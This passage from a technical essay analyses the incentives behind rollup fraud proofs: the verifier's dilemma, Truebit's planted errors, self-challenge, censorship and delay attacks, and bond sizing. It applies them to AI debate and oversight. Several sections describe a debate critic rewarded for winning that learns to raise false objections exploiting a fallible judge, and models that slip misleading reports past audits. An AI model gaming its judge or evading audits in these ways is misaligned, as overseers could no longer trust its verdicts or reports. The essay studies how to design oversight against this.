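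If one wrong answer can change the result, random checks will usually miss it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every task that relies on a black box. Without a challenger, a verifier might have to check every answer, as Chen and colleagues explain. A capable challenger could point directly to the mistake, so the honest-challenger assumption is most valuable for tasks that are not robust.

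Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for tasks that are not robust, in which the verifier needs to ask only one question. It works only if the black box is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at only a few points. The prover encodes its questions and answers as polynomials, and the verifier compares them at a random point. If any answer is wrong, the comparison almost certainly fails. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but its value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier needs a trustworthy way to obtain that value.

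Both of these protocols protect only against provers with limited computing power, because they depend on cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version for robust tasks that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs many more rounds of interaction. All their protocols treat human judgement as fixed, so a verifier would have to settle disagreements between people in some other way. Chen and colleagues have not run experiments and don't know which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

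Having to describe the whole task in advance also limits where the method applies. Someone could write such a description for a literature review with fixed rules for including studies and combining their results. Writing one for an open-ended research project would be much harder, because deciding what to do next is part of the work. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier who has no description of how to do the task.

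## Why anyone would check: challenger incentives

An honest challenger with the right data and software still needs a reason to do the work. When a rollup runs properly, its challengers pay for computers every month and find no fraud. If checking doesn't pay, they may stop, and fraud becomes profitable once nobody checks. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, first arose among the miners who kept Bitcoin and Ethereum running. Miners earned money by racing to add blocks, and time spent verifying other miners' transactions put them behind. The Truebit white paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, attributes a split in Bitcoin's network on 4 July 2015 to the dilemma. The paper also calls it unrealistic to assume that somebody will keep checking a large public system without being paid.

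### The dilemma as a game

Suppose a proposer can steal $18,000 by posting a false claim that nobody challenges. If someone challenges it, the proposer loses a $2,000 bond, half of which goes to the challenger. The only potential challenger can check the claim for $10. Each side has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

| | Challenger checks | Challenger doesn't check |
| --- | --- | --- |
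| False claim | Proposer −$2,000, challenger +$990 | Proposer +$18,000, challenger $0 |
| Correct claim | Proposer $0, challenger −$10 | Proposer $0, challenger $0 |

If the proposer is always honest, the challenger saves $10 by not checking. If the challenger never checks, the proposer steals the money. If the proposer always cheats, the challenger always checks, and then the proposer does better by being honest. The only equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

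The challenger breaks even when the chance of fraud, multiplied by the $1,000 reward, equals the $10 cost, so 1% of claims are false. The proposer breaks even when the challenger checks 90% of the time, because a 10% chance of gaining $18,000 then balances a 90% chance of losing $2,000. With 1% of claims false and 10% of claims unchecked, one claim in a thousand is a successful theft. In general, with checking cost c, reward t, gain G and bond D, the proposer cheats with probability c/t, the challenger checks with probability G/(G + D), and a theft succeeds with probability (c/t) × D/(G + D).

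A bigger bond doesn't help by itself. If the bond rises to $18,000 and the reward stays at $1,000, the proposer still cheats 1% of the time, but the challenger now checks only half the claims, so thefts become five times as common. If half of the larger bond goes to the challenger, thefts fall to about 1 in 1,800 claims. Some fraud remains as long as checking costs anything and the reward for catching fraud is the only reason to check.

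### Two models from the literature

Jiasun Li, in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, finds the same cheating rate, c/t, but in his model an attacker who is caught pays a penalty and still keeps the gain. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain, and the 90% checking rate in the example would require a $20,000 bond. Li's assumption may suit attacks whose proceeds nobody can recover, but a rollup contract rejects a refuted claim before any money leaves.

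Adding challengers makes successful theft more common in this kind of model, because they share the reward. With ten challengers in the example, each checks about 21% of claims. Together they still catch 90% of false claims, but checking covers its cost only if 2.3% of claims are false. Successful thefts rise from 1 in 1,000 claims to about 1 in 440. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, similarly found that the smallest feasible number of validators minimises the chance of failure. Jiasun Li goes further and describes an equilibrium in which, with enough challengers, every attacker attacks and nobody checks, but that doesn't follow from his payoffs, since a lone checker would collect the whole reward and make a profit.

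*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) adds the option of challenging blindly, without searching for fraud first. A blind challenger saves the cost of the search but loses a stake if the claim was correct. Landis's example has equal stakes for both sides, a search cost of 1/24 of a stake and a possible theft of 24 stakes. The paper gives an honesty rate of 67/96, or about 70%, for this example. This isn't an equilibrium, because with that much fraud the validator would do best to search every time. Solving the game with the same numbers gives fraud in 1 claim in 12, a search 24 times out of 25, and no blind challenges. The paper's conclusion that complete honesty isn't an equilibrium still holds.

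Real rollups seem to do much better than this, probably because their challengers have other reasons to check. Jiasun Li considers a challenger who would lose money in a successful attack. If the challenger in the example had $9,000 on the rollup, the cheating rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Landis points out that frequent traders and application developers run nodes anyway because they need the data. Checking may cost them almost nothing extra. Jiasun Li objects that users then have to trust those few parties, and that the temptation to abuse that trust grows with the money at stake.

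### Truebit's planted errors

Truebit's designers looked at two simple payments and rejected both. Paying people to check doesn't ensure that they check properly, since they could approve everything and collect the fee. Paying them only for errors fails when there are hardly any errors to find. So Truebit makes its Solvers, the parties who do the computations, submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks. It works like this:

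1. The Solver posts the hash of a secret random number before taking on a task.
2. It does the task and posts the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. Ethereum adds its next block. The hash of that block, together with the secret number, determines whether the Solver must submit the wrong answer.
4. The Solver submits one of the two. Verifiers check it and commit to challenging it or not, without knowing whether an error was due.
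5. The Solver reveals the secret number. Verifiers who challenged a forced error share a jackpot, and the customer gets the right answer.

If a check costs $10, a jackpot of $10,000 covers a lone Verifier's costs on average, even if no Solver ever cheats. Verifiers can then afford to check everything, and Solvers gain nothing by cheating. Jiasun Li agrees that deliberate attacks can produce this result, but doubts that anyone will want to pay for it. Truebit charges customers a tax, which the white paper estimates at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, or $50 to $500 on a $10 computation.

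A jackpot that big is also worth attacking. One person could challenge a forced error under many names to take most of the prize, so Truebit halves the jackpot for each additional challenge. But this lets a saboteur shrink the jackpot to almost nothing by challenging a hundred times. If this happens a few times, honest Verifiers might leave, and the saboteur could then submit a false answer that nobody checks. The white paper's defence is to have Verifiers pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest Verifiers per task, the chance that at least one checks a given task is over 99%. Maintaining that average depends on enough Verifiers staying after they lose jackpots they had earned.

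A Solver can also weaken the scheme by publishing the secret number early, which shows everyone that no forced error is due and leaves Verifiers little reason to check. Truebit then discards that Solver's answers and draws a new Solver for the task, which gives Verifiers a reason to check again. It burns half of the first Solver's deposit and gives the other half to whoever reported the leak. After the paper first came out, readers found further attacks, including one in which the Solver makes both answers wrong, and the designers patched the protocol again.

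Landis raises a more practical objection for rollups. Probably only proposers run by the project's own foundation would agree to make deliberate mistakes, so validators might check their claims and ignore everyone else's. Landis also considers having the contract itself check claims at random. To deter fraud, the contract would have to check more than G/(G + D) of them, which is 90% in the example above and 96% with Landis's numbers, so this would save little compared with checking everything.

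### Random attention tests

A cheaper approach is to test the validators. In *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025), the rollup contract occasionally picks a registered validator at random after a proposer posts a result. The result is the root of a Merkle tree, and the validator must supply the two hashes directly below the root before a deadline. The contract hashes the two together and checks that the output matches the root. If it doesn't, either the validator or the proposer has the wrong state, and a dispute begins. A validator who doesn't answer in time pays a fine.

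If the contract tests one of N validators with probability p after each result and fines it F for failing, a validator who skips the work loses an average of pF/N per result. Checking is worthwhile if it costs no more than that. Lee assumes that a validator costs $600 a month to run and that the proposer posts a result every ten minutes, which makes about $0.139 per result. With ten validators and a fine of $498, the contract would need to run a test after only 0.28% of results. That is about two tests every five days, or one per validator roughly every 25 days. A dishonest proposer might manage to avoid a test whenever it posts a false result, but this doesn't matter much, because the tests on honest results keep validators working.

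The fine can't replace pay, however, because someone who faces only fines would do better not to register. The standard fee in the model therefore has to cover the cost of checking. A validator can also pass every test and still fail in a real dispute. Lee mentions a misconfigured virtual machine on the rollup Kroma in 2024 as a fault that such a test wouldn't reveal. Because the two hashes are the same for everyone, a lazy validator could probably get them from another node.

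*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) studies schemes that pay nodes to prove they ran the computation. One operator can run it once and register under many names (a Sybil attack). If an extra name costs d and running a node costs c, a reward that doesn't shrink as names are added can support at most 1 + 2d/c independent operators, each with a single name. When names are cheap, existing operators add more of them and leave little for newcomers.

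One scheme, TRACE, requires each name to produce its own cryptographic proof about a record of the computation. On Arbitrum One, with records of about a million entries, this costs $0.91 an hour per name and supports only two operators. Records sixteen times as long would support 29, but by the formula each name would then cost 14 times as much as running the node, and most of that money would go on proofs required only because they are expensive. Anchuri and colleagues also consider a reward that shrinks once the number of names passes a target, which could support 30 operators at the original cost.

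### A proposer that challenges itself

Even when an honest challenger catches a fraud, the proposer that committed it may collect the reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a proposer that also controls a challenger's account. The proposer posts a false claim. If an honest challenger objects, the proposer uses its second account to start another dispute over the same claim and makes sure that this dispute finishes first. The contract then rejects the claim and pays the reward to the proposer's second account.

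If the contract pays a share α of the bond D to the winner, the proposer loses only (1 − α)D. In the earlier example, it would lose $1,000 instead of $2,000, and if the whole bond went to the winner, it would lose only fees. The honest challenger has spent $10 on checking, plus the cost of its own dispute, and gets nothing. The rollup's users are safe this time, but a challenger who expects this outcome has no financial reason to check the next claim.

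A proposer without a second account could auction off the right to win. Since every challenger values the reward at about the same amount, competition pushes the price close to the full reward. If ten bidders' valuations were spread evenly over a $50 range, the proposer's expected loss under Lee's formula would be about $1,009, hardly more than if it had challenged itself. The winning bidder's expected surplus would be $4.55, less than the $10 it spent on checking.

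Burning more of the bond makes self-challenge expensive but also leaves less for honest challengers. According to Lee, Arbitrum's documentation guarantees the winner only 1% of the confiscated funds, though the organisation that governs Arbitrum can pay more. On a bond of 3,600 ether, the guaranteed part is 36 ether.

Lee proposes holding the reward until all disputes over a claim end, or having challengers commit to their decisions in secret and reveal them later. Either would stop a proposer from winning just by finishing first. But with a delayed reward, people who watch pending transactions could still copy an early challenge and claim part of the reward, and secret commitments require extra transactions on Ethereum. The proposer also knows its claim is false before anyone else does, so it can always have its own challenge ready in time.

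### Two goals and one reward

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) examines when a reward scheme can achieve two goals at once: an honest challenger who responds to a fraud should not expect to lose money, and the proposer and its allies should lose at least a fixed fraction of the bond. The model has a single round of challenges and assumes that fewer than half of the challengers work with the proposer.

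Suppose the contract pays the entire reward to whoever gets the first valid challenge onto the chain, and challengers can pay for priority. Checking still costs $10, completing a dispute costs another $40, and the reward is $1,000. Challengers have already spent the $10 when they bid for first place, so each will bid up to $960.

- If the proposer sells the places, its own account can outbid everyone, because it is paying itself. Honest challengers lose their $10. This is a worst case, as the proposer would have to control the order of transactions.
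- If an independent block builder sells them, competition pushes the price towards $960. The winner has almost nothing left to cover the $10, and the losers have nothing at all.

A larger reward doesn't help in either case, because the bids rise with it.

Under fair ordering, the contract chooses one winner at random from the valid challenges that arrive at about the same time. With N challengers, each has a 1/N chance of the reward. Everyone pays for checking, but only the winner pays for the dispute. To break even they need

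αD ≥ N × c_check + c_dispute.

Alternatively, the contract can accept every valid challenge and split the reward equally. Order then makes no difference, but every challenger pays both costs:

αD ≥ N × (c_check + c_dispute).

| Challengers | Reward needed with one random winner | Reward needed if all valid challengers share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $140 | $500 |
| 20 | $240 | $1,000 |
| 96 | $1,000 | $4,800 |
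| 200 | $2,040 | $10,000 |

With a $2,000 bond, half of which goes to challengers, paying one randomly chosen winner can support 96 challengers, while splitting the reward among all challengers can support only 20. Splitting protects challengers from rivals who pay for priority, but it doesn't make the system cheaper to scale.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe sharing as "scale-free" under certain conditions, but the bond D still has to grow with the number of challengers N. They say that if A challengers collude and the coalition must lose at least a fraction η of the bond, the bond only has to satisfy D ≥ cA/(1 − η), where c is the total cost per challenger. N doesn't appear in this formula, but the formula applies only when A/N is greater than 1 − η. A must therefore be greater than (1 − η)N, so D must be greater than cN.

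For example, take 100 challengers with costs of $50 each, 45 of them colluding, and a required loss of 60%. The formula gives a bond of $5,625. If another 100 honest challengers join, the formula still gives $5,625, but the 200 challengers need at least $10,000 in total to cover their costs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result stops applying when the colluding share is too small. They don't mention that even where the result applies, the bond must exceed the challengers' total cost, cN.

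Meeting both goals doesn't resolve the verifier's dilemma, because the first goal also covers only cases where fraud has happened. If 1% of claims are false, a challenger spends $1,000 on checking for every fraud it finds, plus $40 on the dispute. Twenty challengers would need to share a reward of $20,800 per fraud, not $1,000. This figure rises as the bond deters more fraud.

Replacing bisection with a validity proof could make the race less fair. Some rollups are moving towards letting a challenger win a dispute by submitting one such proof. The proof takes time to compute, and a dishonest proposer can start computing it before posting the false claim. Lee and colleagues expect this head start to help proposers collect their own rewards.

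### Paying an AI critic

In AI debate, a developer can require the critic to examine every answer during training. The critic doesn't pay for its computation and can't decline the task, so the behavior its reward reinforces is a bigger concern than lack of effort.

A critic rewarded only for the verdicts it wins, like the one in the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, gets the same reward whether the solution it gets rejected is correct or wrong. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the critic gains by finding objections that cause them. A perfect judge would leave it no reason to lie about a correct solution, but also no reason to admit that the solution was right, because it would get no reward whatever it wrote.

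This is likely to get worse as the proposer improves. If a quarter of solutions are wrong, the critic gets plenty of practice at finding real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, 99 out of 100 debates can only teach it to attack correct work. A rollup challenger also rarely sees fraud, but its software doesn't change while it waits, and it loses its bond if it challenges a correct claim.

A developer could copy that last feature by letting the critic pass and penalising failed objections. Suppose a successful objection earns 1 point, a failed one costs b points and passing earns nothing. If the judge upholds 60% of objections to real errors and 20% of false objections, any b between 0.25 and 1.5 gives the critic a reason to report real errors and to pass when the answer is correct. But the penalty depends on the judge's verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so if the critic learned to make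 false objections succeed 60% of the time too, no value of b would work. This illustration is based on rollup bonds, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

Changing a critic's instructions without changing its reward achieves little. Kenton and colleagues found this when they told their critic to confirm correct solutions. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where critics helped, judges caught more wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. But those critics were free to agree and had not been trained to win, so they had nothing to gain from inventing objections.

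Approving a wrong answer may also do more harm than rejecting a correct one. Elasky and colleagues argue that a mistaken approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. That is a reason to keep the penalty for failed objections low, though not so low that the critic objects to everything.

A developer that knows the right answers can reward the critic for accuracy. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics that see several models' answers to a question and then give their own. The reward is twice the difference between the critic's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the models' average accuracy. If the models were right 25% of the time, a correct critic gains 1.5 points. If they were all right, the critic gains nothing by agreeing and loses 2 points by giving a wrong answer. The critic therefore gains most when the models are wrong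 and has no reason to attack an answer they all got right. But this reward requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

### Planting errors for critics

A developer could apply Truebit's idea to problems whose answers it already knows. It could take correct solutions, insert errors into some of them and mix them in with ordinary debates. For these solutions, the critic's reward would depend on the known answer, not on the judge. If 1% of a proposer's solutions are wrong and the developer plants errors in a fifth of all debates, about 21% of debates will contain an error. In what is probably the closest experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using true answers, but the errors came from the model's own solutions.

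The set should also include untouched correct solutions, or a critic could score perfectly by objecting to everything. If a critic finds all of 100 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of errors of that kind. The result is only weak evidence about how well the critic finds other kinds of errors, such as a subtle flaw in an argument that no one at the company has noticed.

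Planted errors must also resemble real ones. Truebit hides the wrong answer behind a hash and reveals whether it was forced only after the Verifiers have committed themselves. An AI critic, however, reads the solution itself and might learn to recognise the style of whoever inserted the mistake. It could then do well on planted errors but poorly on real ones, much as Landis expected validators to check only the foundation's blocks. Planting mistakes that earlier versions of the proposer made would reduce this risk, provided someone had confirmed they were mistakes.

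### Checking in everyday use

The verifier's dilemma arises again once a model is in use. Every check uses computation, and a critic that finds nothing for months starts to look like a waste of money. One way to use less computation is to stop after an answer, a critique and a verdict, since rebuttals added no measurable benefit in tests by Elasky and colleagues.

A system could also check only some of its answers. For AI models run by strangers, Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits, so that detection doesn't depend entirely on volunteers. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers a proposer that gains V if a misleading report gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. If honest and misleading reports take the same resources to produce, the proposer does at least as well by being honest when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L), which is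 also the checking rate in the rollup game. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough. If audits catch only 80% of the misleading reports they examine, the system has to audit 12.5% of all reports to reach that 10%.

This calculation works for a company that could lose a deposit, but it is less useful for the model itself, which has no money to lose and will respond to a penalty only if trained to. Many AI errors are also unintentional, and the threat of an audit can't deter those, so auditing 10% of answers leaves at least 90% of them in place.

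For honest mistakes, it makes more sense to choose what to check by how much harm an error could do. If a check costs 10 cents, one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error and the critic catches 80% of those errors, checking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $1,250. That might rule out checking restaurant recommendations but not changes to a payroll system. The company running the model pays for the check, but its customers may bear most of the loss. If they do, the company will check too little, like a challenger with no money on the rollup, unless it has to compensate them.

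## Time limits, rounds and the cost of answering every false claim

A challenger who finds fraud still has to win the dispute over it. Bisection keeps the number of moves small, but each move costs money and has to reach Ethereum before a deadline. An attacker can block the honest party's messages, reply as slowly as the rules allow, or open so many disputes that the honest party runs out of money. Donno (2024) writes in *Fraud proofs war* that designers originally expected a single honest challenger to be enough to protect a rollup, but that attackers who can outlast the defenders financially make this much more complex.

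*Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* describes attacks meant to stop a rollup from confirming any result, rather than to get a false one confirmed. Arbitrum's first protocol was vulnerable because each party could play only one match at a time, and a match could last two challenge periods if both sides used up their time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attacker with N accounts. One account posts a false claim, and the others back the correct one. The false claimant plays these accomplices first, and each loses on purpose as slowly as possible. This takes about 2N challenge periods, so ten accounts could delay withdrawals for about twenty weeks. Running all the matches at once would prevent the delay, but ten honest parties facing a hundred attackers would then have to play a thousand matches.

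### Why the challenge period is about seven days

Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure* (2024) points out that when a player misses a turn, the contract can't distinguish a player who is refusing to answer from one whose messages someone is blocking. Many protocols therefore use chess clocks. Each player's clock runs only during that player's turn, and a player whose clock runs out loses. Each clock needs enough time for the honest side's own moves, which take a few hours, plus the longest time an attacker could plausibly block them.

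The allowance for blocked messages accounts for most of the seven days. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* calls it a misconception that the period depends on the number of rounds. Designers chose the period's length for a worse case, in which attackers control a majority of Ethereum's validators and can keep any transaction off the chain. Such attackers can't take ether from an ordinary Ethereum account without the owner's signature, but they can steal from a rollup by posting a false result and blocking every challenge until the result becomes final.

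The only remedy is a fork, in which the rest of the community switches to a version of Ethereum that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT's timeline allows one day to detect the attack, five days to organise the fork and one day to play out the dispute. Buterin, in *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, notes that Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. L2BEAT's estimate is rough, because a simpler kind of fork might be quicker, but an attack on this scale would probably cause confusion and conflict, and the attackers could attack again after the fork.

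The number of rounds matters more when an attacker can delay each message separately. An honest party may have to make about 35 moves in a BoLD dispute. Delaying each move by about five hours would use up a seven-day clock without a long interruption that people might notice. L2BEAT describes a more extreme case, in which rollups post their results to Arbitrum instead of Ethereum. Arbitrum's operator could once delay any transaction by 24 hours, so a dispute with about 60 moves could have needed at least 60 days.

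A shorter challenge period would make withdrawals cheaper, because most users pay an intermediary to advance the money rather than wait seven days. Buterin argued that one or two days would be enough for rollups that still rely on a security council, because those rollups are already exposed to risks about as extreme as a majority attack. One day would cover a challenger who slept for eight hours and then faced a twelve-hour network failure, the longest Ethereum has had. It wouldn't give a newcomer time to set up a node, check the software and feel confident enough to deposit 3,600 ether. Buterin therefore recommended letting any council member extend the period to a week or more. Some readers objected that a shorter period would make a majority attack more tempting.

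L2BEAT settled on a minimum challenge period of five days for Stage 1, its middle grade, and kept seven for Stage 2. Of the five days, its *Stage 1 update* allows one for attackers who pay to block messages and four for network failures. The update also reports that Arbitrum One's period was actually 6 days and 8 hours because of a configuration error. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* gives the default as about 45,818 Ethereum blocks. Ethereum now adds a block every 12 seconds; at 13 seconds per block, the default would last nearly seven days.

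### The price of blocking a message

An attacker who doesn't control a majority of validators can still bribe whoever assembles each Ethereum block to leave out the honest party's move. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, by Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), models this as an auction. In each block, the defender offers a tip for including its move, the attacker sees the offer and makes its own, and the block's builder accepts the higher one. If the dispute lasts T blocks and the defender needs N moves, an attacker with budget A can beat a defender with budget D exactly when

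A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N.

The defender does best by dividing its money equally among its moves. It pays only when a move gets through, but the attacker has to match the defender's offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks.

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes at most about 60 honest moves. An attacker with $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held at the time, could therefore block a defender with less than about $12 million, or $200,000 per move. The defender would need only $5.6 million if about 2% of block builders used Ethereum's standard software, as Berger and colleagues estimate. That software includes the transactions that pay the highest fees, so the attacker would have to fill the whole block with its own transactions, which would cost about 60 times the defender's offer. If each of 20 committee members could insert the defender's move, the defender would need less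 than $1 million.

These figures cover a single dispute, but an attacker could start several at once and force the defender to make more moves. The defender gets its bonds back after winning, but not its tips. L2BEAT's *Cont: Stage 1 challenge period reduction discussion* considers a rule under which the first honest move automatically extends the dispute to seven days, so the defender has to get only one message through during the initial period. Against an attacker with $10 billion, the defender would need about $33 million if that period lasted an hour, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week. A reader warned against analysing such attacks separately, since an attacker could combine bribery with an attempt to knock the defender's computer offline.

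### Four designs for many false claims

In Optimism's dispute game, anyone can answer a claim with a counterclaim, and anyone can answer that counterclaim. Under the rules in *Fault Dispute Game*, a claim fails if even one counterclaim against it stands. All the disputes run at the same time, so the outcome takes about a week however many there are. But an attacker can write a program that posts one counterclaim after another against the correct result, and the honest side has to post a bond with each answer. Coutinho concludes that the better-funded side wins, and believes that a winning attacker would also collect the honest side's bonds.

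Letting strangers play as a team also complicates the clocks. A new claim in Optimism's game inherits the clock of an earlier claim on its own side, whoever posted that claim. In March 2024 Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, found a flaw in the test version that let a malicious player join the honest team, inherit almost enough time to win and claim victory before anyone could respond. Optimism changed the clocks the next month to stop the attacks Offchain Labs had demonstrated. Its rules also give a player extra time if the clock it inherits has almost run out.

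The knockout tournament by Nehab and Teixeira, which Cartesi developed, protects the honest side's money better. Honest players defend one claim with one bond and face one opponent at a time, while false claims also eliminate each other. But each match must allow about a week for blocked messages. Twenty rounds are enough to defeat about a million false claims but could take twenty weeks.

BoLD avoids this delay by running all the disputes at once, but the honest side then has to respond to every false claim at the same time, so its costs rise with the attacker's spending.

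Dave, Cartesi's later design, keeps the tournament but spreads a single week's allowance over the whole dispute:

1. Each claim starts with 21 points.
2. In each round, the contract sorts the claims by points and puts those with similar totals in small groups. Every claim plays the others in its group.
3. Each side has eight hours for possible interference and two hours for its moves.
4. A claim that doesn't win its group loses a point, and a claim with no points left drops out.
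5. The last remaining claim wins, provided at least a week has passed.

An attacker who can block messages for a total of one week can make the honest side miss the deadline in at most 20 matches, so the correct claim always keeps at least one point. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post by Dave's developers, compares the four designs against an attacker who burns 1 million ether.

| Design | Opening bond, in ether | Honest side's expenses, in ether | Delay |
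| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism's dispute game | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| Cartesi's tournament, one level | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

The honest side recovers its expenses after winning, but it needs enough cash to last through the dispute. L2BEAT estimates that defenders need about as much money as attackers in Optimism's game and about a sixth as much in BoLD. The three-week figure for Dave appears to assume a version with shorter rounds, which Dave's designers had left for future work. At 3 ether each, 1 million ether pays for about 333,000 false claims. For that many claims, the same post's figures for the standard version imply a delay of 33 to 35 days.

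### Coutinho's example

Coutinho argued in April 2024 that no choice of bonds could make BoLD both safe and affordable. An attacker can use up the honest side's computing power, transaction budget or bond money. The problem with bonds arises because BoLD searches at three levels of detail. If an attacker makes many claims at one level, the honest side may have to post a bond for each of them at the next level down, where the attacker need not post any.

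To make attackers spend r times as much as defenders, each bond therefore has to be r times the bond at the level below. The lowest bond also has to be r times the cost of computers and transaction fees for one dispute, or the attacker could exhaust those instead. If that basic cost is c, the top bond is c × r³. Coutinho assumes a basic cost of $1,000:

| Defender's advantage | Lowest bond | Middle bond | Top bond |
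| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 100 times | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

Few people could post the $1 million bond. An attacker willing to spend $1 billion to steal several billion could defeat even someone who posted it, if that person had less than $100 million available.

Coutinho suggested using a validity proof to check a larger final step, which would remove the lower levels and their bonds. Attackers could still try to use up the defenders' computing capacity and transaction budgets, so the remaining bond would have to stay high.

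### Arbitrum's reply

Arbitrum's documentation describes the same trade-off. A thousandfold advantage would require a bond of 1 million ether, then worth $2.56 billion, which is unreasonable according to the documentation. Arbitrum One instead launched BoLD in February 2025 with an advantage of 6.46, so defenders would need about $155 million to hold off a $1 billion attack. This calculation allows for gas prices of 500 gwei, five times the price in later comparisons between BoLD and Dave. The bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether follow the pattern in Coutinho's example, each about six and a half to seven times the next.

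Arbitrum argues that the high bonds don't prevent ordinary users from defending the rollup, because strangers can pool their money in a contract without trusting each other. Everyone with funds on the rollup also has a reason to contribute. This is a good argument, but the contributors would have to raise the money during the dispute.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, replied in 2025 to the developers' comparison between BoLD and Dave. Shoup, who helped design BoLD, objected that they had compared Dave with the three-level version of BoLD, although Dave relies on validity proofs and the three-level version doesn't. A one-level version of BoLD could use them too. Suppose an attacker has a budget T, each claim requires a bond B and answering a false claim costs P. The attacker can make T/B claims, so the defender needs at most

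(T/B) × P + B.

The defender's cost is smallest, at 2√(TP), when the bond B equals √(TP), where T is the attacker's budget and P is the cost per answer. If the attacker has 3 million ether and each answer costs 1.3 ether, the bond would be about 2,000 ether and the defence would cost about 4,000. The attacker would need about 750 times as much as the defender. Arbitrum One doesn't use this version, so its users don't have that advantage.

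Shoup's main objection to Dave was that delaying withdrawals is too cheap. With ten-hour rounds, an attacker who blocked no messages could still add 1.75 days with one false claim, at a cost of only the 3-ether bond. If everyone were trying to withdraw the roughly 1 million ether on Arbitrum One's bridge, that delay would cost them about 200 ether in interest at 5% a year. In reply to a reader, Shoup estimated that the loss at the average rate of withdrawals would be only about 1.4 ether, which is less than the bond. But delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether would cost its owner about 24 ether, and there had been a couple of withdrawals that size in the previous 90 days. Whether 3 ether is enough therefore depends on which losses the bond is meant to deter.

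Shoup also proposed a hybrid that stops the game if there are too many false claims. Once an attacker has posted about ten, it becomes cheaper to produce one validity proof for the whole hour of disputed transactions than to keep answering. The defender would never need more than about 1.8 ether, and the bond could be as low as 0.16 ether. Producing a proof every hour could cost $14 million a year, so the hybrid produces one only during an attack. Withdrawals would still take seven days, and users would have to trust the proof system, possibly with a security council as a backup. A reader pointed out that the rollup BOB already used a hybrid of this general kind, called Kailua.

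### Rounds, computation and the judge's attention

AI debate is limited separately by the time that rounds take, the money spent on the debaters' computation, and how much a judge can read and understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with bisection, concerns only the judge's limit. Their paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest side does. The count includes bits of the debate and of the original input, but not the parts of the debate that the judge skips.

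Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, and the longest path from input to output passes through 1,024 of them. In one protocol, the debaters start at the output and take turns pointing to the gate that supports their side, until they reach an input bit. The judge reads every move and then checks that bit. In the other protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits Bob uses to name the gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs.

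| Protocol | Length of debate | Bits the judge reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow one path | 1,024 bits | 1,025 |
| Write out every gate | About 1.05 million bits | 23 |

The protocol with the much longer debate needs less of the judge's attention and only one exchange between the debaters. In both protocols, an honest debater may have to compute all the gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to shorten other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks only that step instead of carrying out the whole procedure. This works if the procedure is a known circuit, but nobody has such a circuit for a human judge. The paper lists judges whose workings the debaters can't see, such as large language models, as an open problem.

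There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions in total. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore needs to read about 20 bits, and choosing them at random saves at most a few. The paper concludes that around 20 bits are enough for an input of this size, however complex the problem. Its theorems support a weaker claim, because the upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. If the number of gates is the cube of the input length, the limit is about 63 bits. That is still very little to read, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

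### When another round helps

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether extra rounds are worthwhile. Rebuttals helped when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against an especially weak judge, but not when Elasky and colleagues tested models without further training.

The critics' incentives may explain the difference. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose false accusations, and only the critic in the training experiment stood to gain from making them. The tasks, models and judges also differed, so this explanation is a guess until someone varies the critic's incentive and the number of rounds in the same experiment.

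If the guess is right, a developer could use rebuttals only in debates where the critic has something to gain by misleading the judge. Optimism's rule about nearly empty clocks also suggests a way to deal with critics that wait until their last turn to call a solution wrong. A debate could end only after the other side has had a chance to answer every new accusation, with a limit on total turns so that neither side could prolong it forever.

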